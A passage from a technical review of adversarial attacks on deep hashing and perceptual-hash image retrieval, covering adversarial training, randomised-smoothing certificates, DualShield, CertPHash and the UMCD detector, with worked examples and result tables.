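| Free, m = 2 | 88.9 | 7.0 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Free, m = 4 | 83.8 | 22.2 | 7.0 | 5.5 |
| Free, m = 8 | 76.9 | 32.8 | 14.6 | 13.0 |
| Free, m = 16 | 68.3 | 27.8 | 12.2 | 11.4 |

At m = 16, the method reduced clean accuracy by 17 points and left MAP under the longest attack barely above the 10% expected by chance. Xiao and colleagues concluded that the trade-off is worse in hashing than in classification, and turned to detection.

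Their comparison with classification suggests that training on attacked examples reduces clean performance by a similar amount in both settings but improves robustness much less for hashing. For a CIFAR-10 classifier at m = 8, they cite a loss of about 10 points in clean accuracy and a gain of 46 under attack. The hashing model lost 8.5 points on clean data and gained only 9.7 under the 100-step attack.

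The task may explain part of this, because a different method, ATRDH, did almost as badly on CIFAR-10. With 64-bit codes, it lowered clean MAP from 79.64% to 63.08%, and MAP under the PgA attack was 14.25%. Each CIFAR-10 image has only one label, so an altered image that lands in the wrong cluster retrieves almost nothing relevant. NUS-WIDE images often have several labels, so the wrong cluster may still contain some relevant images.

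The training method also matters. In Wang and colleagues' tests on NUS-WIDE, ATRDH barely protected CSQ codes, but CgAT raised MAP under HAG from 18.34% to 46.30% with almost the same clean accuracy. A weak inner attack is the more likely reason that free training failed, because the defence held up fairly well against 8 attack steps but not against 40. A lack of class-level codes is an unlikely cause, since CSQ already gives each class a fixed centre. Training CgAT or SAAT on CIFAR-10 would help separate the two explanations, but neither paper includes that test.

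### Why the test must be stronger than the training

The inner step of training finds a harmful change, but not necessarily the worst one. The network may learn to resist the changes a seven-step attack finds but remain vulnerable to others. It may also learn to produce misleading gradients, a form of gradient masking. Either way, testing the model with the same attack used in training would make it look safer than it is. At m = 8, for example, the free-trained model scored 32.8% against 8 attack steps and 13.0% against 100.

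An attack that is strong enough for an undefended model may be too weak for a defended one. On FLICKR-25K with 32-bit codes, Wang and colleagues cut HAG from 2,000 steps to 20 steps of PGD. MAP on the undefended model hardly changed, going from 24.37% to 24.95%. On the ATRDH model, it rose from 45.58% to 52.42%, so the 20-step attack missed much of the damage done by the 2,000-step one.

The type of attack matters even more. The same ATRDH model scored 73.34% on unaltered queries and 73.33% under ProS-GAN, which uses a trained network to generate the altered images. But DHTA lowered the score to 53.26%, SDHA to 40.68% and PgA to 33.80%, so testing only with ProS-GAN would wrongly suggest that the model was immune.

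The CgAT and SAAT tests use only gradient-based attacks, so their results can't rule out gradient masking. It would be useful to add a gradient-free attack and to test budgets above the 8/255 used in training. Even then, a score under attack is only an upper limit on robustness, because a better attack could lower it. Ruling that out requires a proof, such as a certificate from randomised smoothing.

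### Newer defences

In cross-modal hashing, images and text share one code space, so a sentence can retrieve a photograph and vice versa. *DRFGD* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a defence for these systems that leaves the hashing network unchanged. A separate network, trained on ordinary and attacked examples, rebuilds each image or text before the system hashes it. It tries to separate features that survive an attack from those an attack easily changes, and uses the stable ones to guide the rebuilding.

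DRFGD generally did better than earlier defences, though often by small margins. With 32-bit codes from the hashing model DADH on NUS-WIDE, a black-box attack on the images lowered MAP for finding text to 43.81% without a defence. Under the same attack, MAP was 61.87% with ATRDH, 64.97% with SAAT and 66.31% with DRFGD. On unaltered queries, DRFGD scored 77.49%, compared with 71.58% for ATRDH and 73.26% for SAAT. Yu and colleagues don't report the undefended model's score on unaltered queries, so how much the defence lowers MAP on them is unknown.

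Separating the two kinds of feature seems to contribute less than the choice of code. When Yu and colleagues removed the loss that separates them, MAP under a targeted attack on another NUS-WIDE model fell only from 67.41% to 66.82%. When they removed the loss that pulls a rebuilt item's code towards the codes of related items and away from those of unrelated ones, it fell to 58.40%. They did not test an attack designed to work through the rebuilding network, which a white-box attacker would probably try first.

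DINOHash is a perceptual hash for recognising AI-generated images after someone has edited them. Singhi, Yadav and colleagues (2025), in *Provenance Detection for AI-Generated Images*, start with DINOv2, a general-purpose image network trained without labels. They reduce its 768 output numbers to 96 uncorrelated ones and use their signs as the code. The hash has to find copies of one particular picture, so a code shared by all pictures of huskies would be useless, and the natural code for an altered copy is that of the original.

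Singhi and colleagues also train the network on attacked examples, and say this makes attacks extremely difficult even for someone with the weights. Their main experiments can't confirm that claim, because they test ordinary edits such as cropping, compression and blurring. Adversarial training may work better for matching copies than for class search. The image-attribution network ARIA, which also searches for an original picture, lost little accuracy under attack, but that was in an exact search over full-precision embeddings.

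## What does randomised smoothing guarantee for a hash code?

After adversarial training, a better attack might still succeed. Randomised smoothing can rule this out for small changes to the input. It replaces a single decision with a majority vote over many noisy copies of the input. The size of the majority determines a certified radius, within which no change can reverse the vote.

### A vote between two answers

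Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved the sharpest form of this guarantee. Let f be any procedure that takes an input x and returns either A or B. Add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value, and suppose that f returns A for a share p of the noisy copies, where p is more than half. The smoothed decision at x is then A, and it remains A after every change whose L2 length is less than

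R = σΦ⁻¹(p).

Here Φ(z) is the probability that a draw from the standard normal distribution falls below z, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. The radius is σ if 84.1% of the copies give A, and 2σ if 97.7% do.

The proof looks for the f that would suit the attacker best:

1. The noisy copies of x form a round cloud centred on x. Changing x by δ moves the whole cloud by δ without altering its shape.
2. All we know about f is that it returns A on a share p of the original cloud. In the worst case, the points where it returns A are those that become rarest when the cloud moves.
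3. Moving the cloud makes a point rarer the further back it lies, measured along the direction of δ. The worst f therefore returns A behind a flat boundary at right angles to δ, and B in front of it.
4. For a share p of the original cloud to lie behind this boundary, the boundary must be σΦ⁻¹(p) ahead of x. Until the centre of the moving cloud reaches it, more than half of the copies still give A.

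With p = 97.7%, for example, A keeps at least 84.1% of the vote after a change of length σ. A change just over 2σ could reverse the decision for the worst-case f, so p alone does not guarantee a radius larger than 2σ.

The proof holds for any f, so f can include a neural network, the rounding to bits and the comparison of codes. The sign function's flatness, which makes a failed attack hard to interpret, does not affect the certificate.

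Nobody can calculate p exactly for a real network, so the system must estimate it. Cohen and colleagues use a small batch of noisy copies to guess the most common output, then a larger, independent batch to find a lower bound on p. If all n copies in the second batch give that output, the bound is α^(1/n), where α is the accepted probability of error. With n = 1,000 and α = 0.001, the bound is 0.9931 and the radius is 2.46σ, which is the largest radius 1,000 copies can certify, even if noise never changes the output.

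### One vote for each bit

Each bit of a hash code is a two-way decision, so the system can take a separate vote on each bit, using the same noisy copies for all of them, and search with the resulting code. To keep the probability of any error in a 64-bit code below 0.001, the system allows each bit an error probability of 0.001/64. If all 1,000 copies agree on a bit, its certified radius is then about 2.29σ. The radius rises to 3.06σ if 10,000 copies all agree, and to 3.69σ if 100,000 do.

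A change of length r can flip only the bits whose certified radius is r or less, so the number of such bits is an upper bound on how far the code can move in Hamming distance. The next table applies this to the eight-bit husky query from the first section. The vote shares are invented, and the example assumes that they are known exactly and that the majority vote gives the same code as before.

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
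|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of copies in the majority | 99.9% | 62% | 84% | 98% | 99% | 77% | 69% | 93% |
| Certified radius | 3.09σ | 0.31σ | 0.99σ | 2.05σ | 2.33σ | 0.74σ | 0.50σ | 1.48σ |

A change of length σ can flip at most four bits (2, 3, 6 and 7). The stored husky started at distance 2 and the teapot at distance 6, so this count alone doesn't rule out the two swapping places.

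The husky's and the teapot's codes differ only in positions 1, 2, 5 and 7, and the query agrees with the husky in all four. Flipping any other bit of the query's code changes its distance to both items equally. If bits 2 and 7 flip, the two items tie, so the teapot can rank above the husky only if at least three of those four bits flip. The next weakest is bit 5, with a radius of 2.33σ, so no change to the query shorter than that can put the teapot above the husky.

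### Codes that are linear in the input

Suppose the attacker can change the embedding directly, and that each bit is the sign of w·v, as with random hyperplanes. Adding noise to the embedding v adds a normally distributed number with standard deviation σ‖w‖ to w·v. The noisy bit therefore agrees with the original one with probability

p = Φ(|w·v| / (σ‖w‖)).

The probability p that a bit stays the same under noise is always more than half, so the majority vote returns the bit that the code already had. Putting p into the formula for the radius cancels the noise level and gives R = |w·v|/‖w‖, which is the bit margin.

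For a linear code, smoothing therefore produces the same bits with the same margins, but requires thousands of extra calculations. Its certificate is slightly worse than one from measuring the margin directly, because the system has to estimate p from a sample. Cohen and colleagues likewise prove that smoothing any two-way linear classifier leaves it unchanged, and that its certified radius is exactly the distance to the boundary.

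The linear case also shows how much the bit-by-bit count can overstate the danger. In the earlier example with 1,024 coordinate signs, half of the margins are smaller than 0.021. A change of length 0.021 can cross any one of those 512 boundaries, so the bit-by-bit count is 512. But by Pythagoras, a single change of that length can cross only about 97 of them. Flipping all 512 bits takes a change of length 0.27, about 13 times as long.

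Each certificate in this example is exact, but adding them up gives a loose bound because each one assumes that the attacker uses the whole budget on a single bit. Taking a single vote on the relevant question, such as whether two codes are close enough to match, avoids this problem.

### When the map is curved

A neural network's boundaries are curved, and a small region where a bit takes the opposite value may lie very close to an image. Suppose a bit is +1 everywhere except in a thin slab that begins 0.1σ from the image and ends at 0.2σ. An attacker can flip the bit with a change of just over 0.1σ. But only about 4% of the noisy copies fall in the slab, so about 96% vote for +1, and the vote's certified radius is 1.76σ.

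Smoothing helps here because the attacker relied on a slab too thin to change the vote. If the boundary is nearly flat over distances of a few σ, the result is close to the linear case and smoothing helps little. Smoothing would also erase any distinction that the network had correctly learned within the slab.

The noise has to be large compared with the changes it protects against. With σ = 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1, the noise added to a 512 by 512 colour image has a length of about 89, while the largest radius that 5,000 noisy copies can certify at α = 0.001 is 0.30. An ordinary network is not trained on such noisy images and may give them erratic codes. Cohen and colleagues therefore trained their classifiers on noisy images, and found that more noise allowed larger certified radii but lowered accuracy.

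### Smoothing embeddings, distances or decisions

A search system could smooth any of several quantities. Wu, Zhang and Huang (2022), in *RetrievalGuard*, average the embeddings of noisy copies of the query and search with that average. They want the first item returned to remain in the right class.

Let d be the distance from the query to the nearest wrong item, minus the distance to the nearest right one. If the query's averaged embedding moves by less than d/2, the right item gets further away by less than d/2 and the wrong item gets nearer by less than d/2, so the first result is still of the right class. Wu and colleagues then prove that averaging limits how fast the embedding can move. If no embedding is longer than F, a change of length r moves the average by at most 2F(2Φ(r/2σ) − 1). Setting this equal to d/2 gives the certified radius:

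r = 2σΦ⁻¹(1/2 + d/(8F)).

Their example of a function that reaches the limit is in effect a hash bit, since it takes a one-dimensional input and returns F times the input's sign. Because d cannot exceed 2F, the radius cannot exceed 1.35σ, however clear the match is.

Kakizaki, Fukuchi and Sakuma (2025), in *Deterministic and Probabilistic Certified Defenses for Content-Based Image Retrieval*, average the distances instead. For each stored image, they calculate the mean distance from the noisy copies of the query, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. If this mean is s, a change of length r can move it no further than

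Φ(Φ⁻¹(s) − r/σ) or Φ(Φ⁻¹(s) + r/σ).

This gives every stored image a smallest and a largest possible distance after the attack. The worst rank a relevant image could fall to is the number of images whose smallest distance is no greater than the relevant image's largest distance. The certificate guarantees that an image's rank changes by no more than a chosen number of places. Wu and colleagues' guarantee covers only the first result.

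In the earlier example, the neighbour is at cosine 0.8 and the best of a million unrelated items is at about 0.15. If the noise left these similarities unchanged, averaging the embeddings would certify that the neighbour stays ahead for changes up to 0.42σ, and averaging the distances would certify this up to 0.43σ.

A vote among noisy copies can certify a much larger radius than their average distance can. The system could check which of the two items is nearer to each copy. If the neighbour were nearer for all of 1,000 copies, the theorem would give a radius of 2.46σ. An average distance of 0.3 could come from copies that are all at 0.3 or from a mixture of copies at 0 and 1, and the bound has to allow for the mixture, which is easier to attack. A unanimous vote shows that the order never changed. Rounding each comparison to a yes or a no therefore makes the certificate stronger, although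 rounding an embedding to bits can make the attack easier.

### DualShield

DualShield, the defence that *Double Down on Defense* proposes, smooths a yes-or-no decision. It protects existing perceptual hashes without retraining their networks.

In the first stage, which the paper calls hardening, DualShield alters a picture before its owner publishes it. It changes each pixel value by up to 16/255, over 200 small steps. These changes are meant to keep noisy and attacked versions of the picture matching it, and to keep unrelated pictures from matching. The altered picture becomes the reference and is the only version the public sees.

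The second stage runs when someone submits a query:

1. Add fresh noise with σ = 0.10 to both the reference and the query, and hash them.
2. Count a match if at most 20% of the bits differ.
3. Repeat this for 100 noisy pairs and take the majority answer.
4. Repeat it for another 5,000 pairs to find a lower bound on the share of pairs that give this answer, and convert the bound to a radius.

The reference and the query together form one input to the theorem. If an attacker can change only the query, the combined input changes by the same distance as the query does, so the radius applies to the query without adjustment.

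The paper reports tests of eight hashes, each on 300 pairs of pictures, with L2 budgets of 40, 90 and 180. The table gives averages over the hashes and budgets. Success means that an altered copy no longer matches its original.

| | White-box attack success | Black-box attack success | Certified L2 radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 98.6% | 20.6% | none for six of the hashes |
| Voting only | 43.8% | 18.0% | 0.252 |
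| Voting and hardening | 11.8% | 1.3% | 0.299 |

Hardening accounts for 32 points of the 87-point drop in white-box success and nearly all of the improvement against black-box attacks. Only someone who controls a picture before its release can harden it, so a search engine that indexes pictures already in circulation would get the results in the middle row at best.

White-box success rates also varied widely with the attack budget and the hash. The defence stopped nearly every white-box attack at the smallest budget, but at the largest, which visibly degrades the picture, 31% succeeded on average and 98% succeeded against a hash called SimDINO. No attacks succeeded against another hash, C-PDQ, but with the settings in this test it also matched every pair of unrelated pictures, with or without the defence. Excluding C-PDQ, the average white-box success rate is 13.5%.

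Hardening can make a hash worse at matching copies of an image after ordinary edits. For SSCD, an image descriptor designed to detect copies, the mildest crop tested prevented a match in 79% of cases after hardening, compared with 2% before. The certificate does not cover these crops, because cropping shifts the whole picture and changes its pixel values by far more than the certified radius.

Hardening also visibly alters pictures for some hashes. The paper measures similarity to the original picture with SSIM, a score that is 1 for identical pictures. Hardened pictures averaged 0.99 for C-PDQ but 0.70 for DINOHash. The smallest attack on an undefended DINOHash gave pictures a score of 0.63.

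### How large is a radius of 0.3?

A certificate can be compared with the attacks in earlier sections only if the pixel scales and image sizes match. DualShield's radius and the usual attack budget of 8/255 both use pixel values between 0 and 1. A change of 8/255 to every value of a 224 by 224 colour image has an L2 length of about 12.2 (3,100 on the 0 to 255 scale, as given earlier). But DualShield works on 512 by 512 images, where the same change has a length of 27.8.

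The certified radius of 0.3 is about one ninetieth of that. A change of this size, spread evenly over the picture, would alter each value by less than a tenth of one grey level. The smallest budget in the paper's attack tests is over 130 times the certified radius. The proof therefore does not cover those tests, and their low success rates are evidence only about the attacks that the researchers tried.

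With σ = 0.10 and α = 0.001, the formula gives a maximum radius of 0.2993 when all 5,000 copies agree, and seven of the eight hashes have exactly this average radius. Their votes were so one-sided that the number of samples set the limit, so a radius of 0.3 doesn't measure how robust the hashes are. Using 100,000 copies, twenty times as many, would raise the maximum only to 0.38. A larger σ would raise it faster, but would also expose the hashes to more noise.

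Classifiers trained to tolerate noise do better, but still not well enough to cover the usual attacks. The next table gives Cohen and colleagues' results on ImageNet at 224 by 224 pixels, using the noise level that worked best for each radius. Certified accuracy is the share of images that the smoothed classifier labels correctly with a certificate of at least that radius. The last column shows how much each pixel value changes if the radius is spread evenly over all of them.

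| L2 radius | Certified accuracy | Accuracy without an attack | Change per value, out of 255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 67% | 0.3 |
| 1.0 | 37% | 57% | 0.7 |
| 2.0 | 19% | 57% | 1.3 |
| 3.0 | 12% | 44% | 2.0 |

These figures are from 2019, and better training has probably improved on them. But the gap to 12.2 is wide, and the formula suggests that more noise alone won't close it. Even if all 100,000 noisy copies gave the same result, a radius of 12.2 would need σ = 3.2. With pixel values between 0 (black) and 1 (white), that much noise would leave hardly anything of the picture.

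An L2 certificate is better suited to attacks that change only a few pixels. A perturbation with an L2 length of 1.0 is enough to change one pixel value from black to white, or 100 values by 25 out of 255 each. A certificate that is almost useless against an attacker who changes every pixel slightly could therefore still limit one who can change only a few.

### Networks built to be verified

Another way to get a guarantee is to work out every output a network could produce from a given range of inputs. *CERTPHASH* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) trains a perceptual hash for this purpose. Its simplest tool, interval bound propagation, carries lower and upper limits on each value through the network one layer at a time.

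In one toy example, the input lies between −1 and 2. The first layer multiplies it by 2, giving a range of −2 to 4. The network then replaces negative values with zero, so the range becomes 0 to 4. Multiplying by 3 and then by 4 gives a final range of 0 to 48. If every output in the final range is close enough to the original hash to count as a match, no permitted change to the input can prevent a match. Unlike the vote used in randomised smoothing, this method involves no sampling and no probability of error.

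In a large network, the limits quickly become too wide to be useful, because each layer's limits are calculated as if all its inputs could take their worst values at once, even if no real picture could produce that combination. Yang and colleagues therefore include the limits in the training loss. One term penalises the largest possible distance between a picture's hash and its intended value, another penalises pairs of different pictures whose hashes could come too close, and a third keeps the limits stable early in training.

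The paper reports that, for changes of up to 8/255 per pixel value, 100% of test pictures were certified against changes that would prevent a match, and 95% against collisions with other pictures in the test set. For a network with ordinary adversarial training, the figures were 0.01% and 0%. The bounds for that network were too loose to prove robustness, so its low figures do not mean that an attacker could fool it on nearly every picture.

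This appears much stronger than DualShield's certificate because it covers the full budget that most attack papers use, but the pictures were no larger than 64 by 64 pixels. Kakizaki and colleagues found that the same kind of limits worked for image search on small images such as those in CIFAR-10. When they trained a VGG network on 224 by 224 pixel photographs of birds, training collapsed, and the network returned the same features for every image.

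The two CertPHash hashes included in DualShield's tests also performed less well there. C-PDQ matched every unrelated pair, and the other matched about 6% of them. This may be partly because the tests used a single matching threshold for all eight hashes, while Yang and colleagues set one for each type of hash.

Unlike a secret random rotation of the embeddings, both kinds of certificate hold against an attacker who knows the weights, the noise level and the whole procedure, as long as any noise is freshly sampled.

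### From one pair to a whole collection

Certifying a match between one query and one reference takes a lot of computation. DualShield hashes 5,100 noisy pairs, or 10,200 pictures, while an ordinary system hashes the query once. Cohen and colleagues needed 110 seconds to certify one ImageNet picture with 100,000 noisy copies.

Voting without a certificate takes much less computation. With 100 copies, the classifier took 0.15 seconds per picture, but it abstained on 12% of them because the vote was too close. With 10,000 copies, it abstained on 1%. An attacker could deliberately make the vote close, so a search system would need a rule for undecided bits or matches. Comparing the query's code with that of a single denoised copy takes even less computation and also gives no certificate.

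Searching a larger collection reduces the certified radius only slightly. If a system made a million comparisons with an error allowance of 0.001 each, up to a thousand certificates could be wrong on average. To keep the chance of even one error below 0.001, the allowance for each comparison would have to be one in a billion. With 5,000 unanimous copies, that stricter allowance lowers the radius from 2.99σ to 2.64σ.

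Computation is a bigger obstacle. When the attacker can alter only the query, Kakizaki and colleagues run 100,000 noisy copies of it through the network, plus each stored image once. With 1,000 stored images, this takes 101,000 passes. With a million, the system could compute the stored images' embeddings in advance, but it would still have to calculate 100 billion distances for each query. If the attacker can alter the stored images instead, each one needs its own noisy copies, so 1,000 images take about 100 million passes.

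The hardest problem is that a search compares items with one another. A match decision is safe if the query is well inside a fixed threshold, but a ranking is safe only if each relevant item stays ahead of every competitor, and a large collection has many competitors at nearly the same distance. With 100,000 noisy copies, Kakizaki and colleagues can estimate a distance to within about 0.008 for 1,000 stored images, or about 0.010 for a million. If two items' distances differ by less than twice this error, the system cannot establish their original order, so it cannot certify that order under attack.

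A looser guarantee is more realistic. Kakizaki and colleagues count a query as certified if at least one image of the right class is guaranteed to stay among the first K results. In their tests, with 100 queries and 1,000 stored images, smoothing also reduced ordinary accuracy less as K grew. A system that uses codes only to find a shortlist needs roughly this guarantee, because its second stage can restore the order of the shortlisted images.

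Taking the smoothed vote only on candidates from an ordinary code search, say 1,000 of them, saves computation, but the guarantee then no longer covers the whole search. The vote, like re-ranking, cannot recover a true neighbour that the first stage missed, even if the certificate for that pair is correct. To cover the whole search, the first stage must also use smoothed codes, with either an exhaustive comparison or an index proved to return the nearest ones.

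## What traces does a shifted query leave in the code and the results?

A system can also check each incoming query for signs of an attack without changing its network or codes. UMCD, Xiao and colleagues' detector, runs three tests on each query and rejects any query that fails at least one. The detector is unsupervised, meaning its thresholds come from honest queries alone, so it needs no examples of attacks and isn't tied to a particular set of them.

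### Three tests

The distance test computes the average Hamming distance between the query's code and the codes of the top results, and rejects the query if that average is too large. An unaltered husky image returns huskies whose codes are a few bits away. An untargeted attack such as HAG pushes the query's code away from the huskies' codes but not toward any particular target, so even the closest results may be many bits away.

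A targeted attack passes the distance test because its code ends up among those of the target class's stored items. The quantisation test is meant to catch it by adding up the gaps between the network's outputs and the bits they become, and rejecting a query when the total is unusually low. For the husky query in the first section, the total was 4.0. A targeted attack keeps pushing every output towards a target bit, and a hundred steps might leave all eight at 0.99 or −0.99, for a total of 0.08. Unaltered images rarely get that close to ±1, because training has to find one set of weights for all images, while an attack adjusts the pixels of a single image.

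An untargeted attack can ruin the ranking before it flips every bit, so it often leaves some outputs well short of ±1. But about 60% of the untargeted attacks on ImageNet also had totals near zero.

The quantisation test may work less well on a network that has learned to give outputs close to ±1, because the honest totals are then low too. Xiao and colleagues gave the quantisation loss a weight of only 0.0001. They used CSQ, a hashing method introduced in *Central Similarity Quantization for Efficient Image and Video Retrieval* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2019). The supplement to that paper's 2020 conference version gives a weight of 0.05. The two implementations may scale the loss differently, but the test would be worth repeating with a larger weight.

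The denoising test blurs the query by averaging neighbouring pixels, then measures how much the network's outputs change. An attack's changes are mostly fine patterns that blurring removes, so the code tends to return to what it was before the attack. Slightly blurring an unaltered photograph should hardly change its code. The test needs only one altered copy of the query, while randomised smoothing takes a vote over thousands of copies. It detects both untargeted and targeted attacks, but is less effective against targeted ones. Xiao and colleagues attribute this to the extra gradient steps, which move the image so far into the region with the wrong code that slight blurring doesn't bring it out.

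### How far a reversed code lies from other classes

Xiao and colleagues calculate what result the distance test should give in an ideal case. They assume perfect codes, meaning that all images of a class have the same K-bit code and the codes of the C classes are as far apart as possible. They also assume that the attack flips every bit of the query's code.

1. Take one bit position. The classes differ most often if half of them have +1 there and half have −1.
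2. There are C(C − 1)/2 pairs of classes, and (C/2)² of them differ in this bit. Two classes picked at random therefore differ with probability p = C/(2(C − 1)). This is 0.56 for 10 classes and 0.505 for 100, and it approaches 1/2 as C grows.
3. If the bits are independent, the distance between two classes follows a binomial distribution, like the number of heads in K tosses of a coin that lands heads with probability p. Its mean is Kp and its variance is Kp(1 − p).
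4. Reversing the query's code turns each distance D into K − D. The distance to any other class now has mean K(1 − p) and the same variance.

With 64 bits and many classes, the distance from the shifted query to another class has a mean of 32 and a standard deviation of √(64 × ½ × ½) = 4. That distance is within three standard deviations of the mean, between 20 and 44, more than 99% of the time. The query's own class is now 64 bits away. An unmodified query would be at distance 0 from its class, so a threshold between 0 and 20 should separate shifted and unmodified queries.

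### When the codes are not perfect

The range of 20 to 44 applies to one class picked at random, but the top results come from whichever class is nearest. The next table uses the same binomial distribution, with p = 1/2, to show how the nearest class gets closer as the number of classes grows.

| Number of other classes | 9 | 99 | 999 | 9,999 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median distance to the nearest | 26 | 22 | 19 | 17 |
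| Chance that the nearest is under 20 bits away | 0.7% | 7% | 54% | over 99.9% |

Even 17 bits would be easy to distinguish from 0. A bigger problem is the assumption that the bits are independent, which doesn't hold for CSQ. Its fixed class codes, called centres, come from a Hadamard matrix, a square array of +1s and −1s in which any two rows differ in exactly half their positions. With 64 bits and up to 64 classes, all the centres are 32 bits apart, and a reversed code is also 32 bits from every other class's centre. This separation is better for the detector than the theory predicts.

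For 65 to 128 classes, CSQ also uses each row with every bit flipped, so the available centres form 64 opposite pairs. The ImageNet collection in CSQ's experiments has 100 classes, and any 100 centres drawn from these pairs include at least 36 complete pairs. At least 72 classes therefore have another class exactly opposite them. If an attack flips every bit in the code of a query from one of these classes, the query lands on the opposite class's centre. The search then returns images of the opposite class at distance 0, so the distance test does not detect the attack.

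More generally, reversal makes the class furthest from the query the nearest one. Perfect codes by definition spread the classes as widely as possible, and this spread can therefore weaken the test.

CSQ draws its centres at random when there are more than 128 classes, or fewer bits. *Deep Hashing With Minimal-Distance-Separated Hash Centers* objects that such centres can be arbitrarily close, and Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025) add in *Deep Hashing with Semantic Hash Centers for Image Retrieval* that they may even coincide. With 100 classes and random 16-bit centres, the nearest other class is typically only 3 or 4 bits from a reversed code, and unaltered queries may well be that far from their own class. Chen and colleagues propose deliberately placing related classes close together, subject to a minimum distance. A husky query would then need fewer bit changes to reach the malamutes, and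 the distance test would probably be less likely to detect the shift.

The distance test works even when an attack doesn't reverse the whole code. Suppose an attack flips m of 64 bits without regard to the other classes. The huskies are then m bits from the query. A class that started 32 bits away stays about 32 bits away on average, because roughly half the flips remove a difference and half add one. With 10 flips, the huskies still come first, so the attack fails. The search begins to return other classes at about 22 flips, when the huskies are as far away as the nearest of the 99 other classes, but by then the top results are more than 20 bits from the query.

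The test works less well against an attack that takes the other classes into account. In the earlier four-bit example, the two nearest items were at an average distance of 0.5 from the unaltered query, 1.5 from HAG's code and 1 from PgA's. The distance for PgA, Wang and colleagues' attack, is smaller than HAG's because PgA's reference code also depends on the irrelevant items. With many evenly spread classes, the irrelevant codes nearly cancel out, so this advantage should be small. UMCD's tests did not include PgA.

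Real codes also scatter around their centres, and without class-based training this scatter can hide an attack completely. In the earlier calculation with 64 random hyperplanes, a true neighbour was 13 bits from the query and the closest of a million unrelated items was also about 13 bits away, so the distance test would be useless. With 1,024 coordinate signs, the neighbour was 210 bits away and the closest unrelated item was 436 bits away, so the test could work well.

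### What UMCD caught

Xiao and colleagues trained CSQ models with a ResNet50 network on CIFAR-10, ImageNet, MS-COCO and NUS-WIDE. On unaltered queries, MAP was between 84% and 88%. They attacked the models with HAG, DHTA (a targeted attack) and an untargeted version of the Carlini-Wagner (CW) attack, which looks for the smallest change that works. HAG and DHTA ran for 100 steps with a budget of 8 on the 0 to 255 scale.

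The five rival detectors all come from work on classifiers. Four smooth or simplify the image and check whether the output changes. UMCD also uses one of these, MeanBlur, as its denoising test. The fifth, local intrinsic dimensionality (LID), measures how an image's internal features are arranged relative to those of its neighbours. The table gives the percentage of attacks each detector misses when it wrongly rejects 5% of honest queries.

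| | HAG: MeanBlur | HAG: UMCD | DHTA: MeanBlur | DHTA: UMCD | CW: MeanBlur | CW: UMCD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 11.60 | 7.50 | 26.90 | 0.40 | 2.40 | 0.15 |
| ImageNet | 0.76 | 0.42 | 4.54 | 0.34 | 0.94 | 0.47 |
| MS-COCO | 0.00 | 0.00 | 2.12 | 1.12 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| NUS-WIDE | 0.19 | 0.00 | 4.29 | 1.29 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

UMCD's biggest gains are on CIFAR-10. Blurring probably works badly there because the images are only 32 pixels wide, so it removes real detail and shifts the codes of unaltered images too. On the other datasets, blurring alone already missed fewer than 1% of untargeted attacks and 5% of targeted ones.

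LID did better than UMCD in one case, missing 0.08% of the targeted attacks on NUS-WIDE. But it missed 48% of the CW attacks on the same collection and 76% of those on ImageNet, so its results depend heavily on the attack.

UMCD also takes little compute. Its main extra computation is processing the blurred copy, and queries took under 50 milliseconds on average.

Xiao and colleagues also measured detection with the denoising test alone, then with the distance test, the quantisation test or both added. These are the detection rates in per cent, with a larger budget of 32.

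| | Denoising only | With distance | With quantisation | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, untargeted | 81.6 | 98.7 | 81.7 | 98.8 |
| CIFAR-10, targeted | 74.6 | 75.8 | 98.3 | 99.5 |
| ImageNet, untargeted | 91.1 | 95.2 | 95.0 | 99.2 |
| ImageNet, targeted | 83.4 | 84.6 | 98.3 | 99.6 |
| MS-COCO, untargeted | 99.5 | 99.7 | 99.9 | 99.9 |
| MS-COCO, targeted | 90.8 | 91.0 | 97.8 | 97.8 |
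| NUS-WIDE, untargeted | 97.6 | 97.6 | 99.6 | 99.6 |
| NUS-WIDE, targeted | 89.0 | 89.0 | 98.5 | 98.5 |

The distance test removed over 90% of the misses on untargeted attacks on CIFAR-10 but only about half on ImageNet, where the quantisation test caught most of the rest. One would expect this gap if the codes had 64 bits, because CIFAR-10's ten centres would all be 32 bits apart, while ImageNet's would include opposite pairs.

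Xiao and colleagues conclude that all three tests are indispensable, although they did not try the other two without the denoising test. Adding the distance test to the other two changed nothing on MS-COCO and NUS-WIDE. The other two had left little to catch, but the images' multiple labels may also be a reason. CSQ gives an image with several labels its own centre, by majority vote among those labels' centres, so the stored codes fill more of the space and a shifted query is more likely to land near one.

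### An attacker who knows the tests

The results so far are for an attacker who knows the network's weights but doesn't know UMCD is in use. Xiao and colleagues also designed an attack that takes all three tests into account. At its most evasive setting, detection fell to about 40%, but only about 45% of attempts succeeded. If the detection rate applies to the successful images, about 27% of attempts (0.45 × 0.6) both succeeded and escaped detection. That low rate is a real obstacle mainly for an attacker who must alter one particular photograph, since others can try several.

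Another experiment used a budget of 32 and allowed more false alarms. The table shows the percentage of these informed attacks that the detectors caught.

| | False alarms | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet | MS-COCO | NUS-WIDE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MeanBlur | 10% | 3.4 | 2.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| UMCD | 10% | 95.6 | 88.2 | 46.5 | 62.0 |
| UMCD | 20% | 97.9 | 91.8 | 67.4 | 79.0 |

Combining the tests clearly helps, since blurring alone catches almost none of these attacks. But to reach the figures in the middle row, the operator would have to reject one honest query in ten. The weakest cases are MS-COCO and NUS-WIDE, where UMCD caught nearly every uninformed attack, and Xiao and colleagues do not explain why. One possibility is that the distance test adds so little on these collections that the attacker effectively has only two tests to pass. The attack was the best its designers found after trying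 a few settings, so a better one could lower all of these figures.

### Most alarms are false when attacks are rare

Honest queries usually far outnumber attacks, so even a 5% false-alarm rate can make most alarms false. Suppose that one query in 1,000 is an attack and that the detector catches 99% of attacks. In a million queries, it catches 990 of the 1,000 attacks but also rejects 49,950 of the 999,000 honest queries. Only about 2% of its 50,940 alarms are true.

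Catching every attack would hardly change this figure, but fewer false alarms would:

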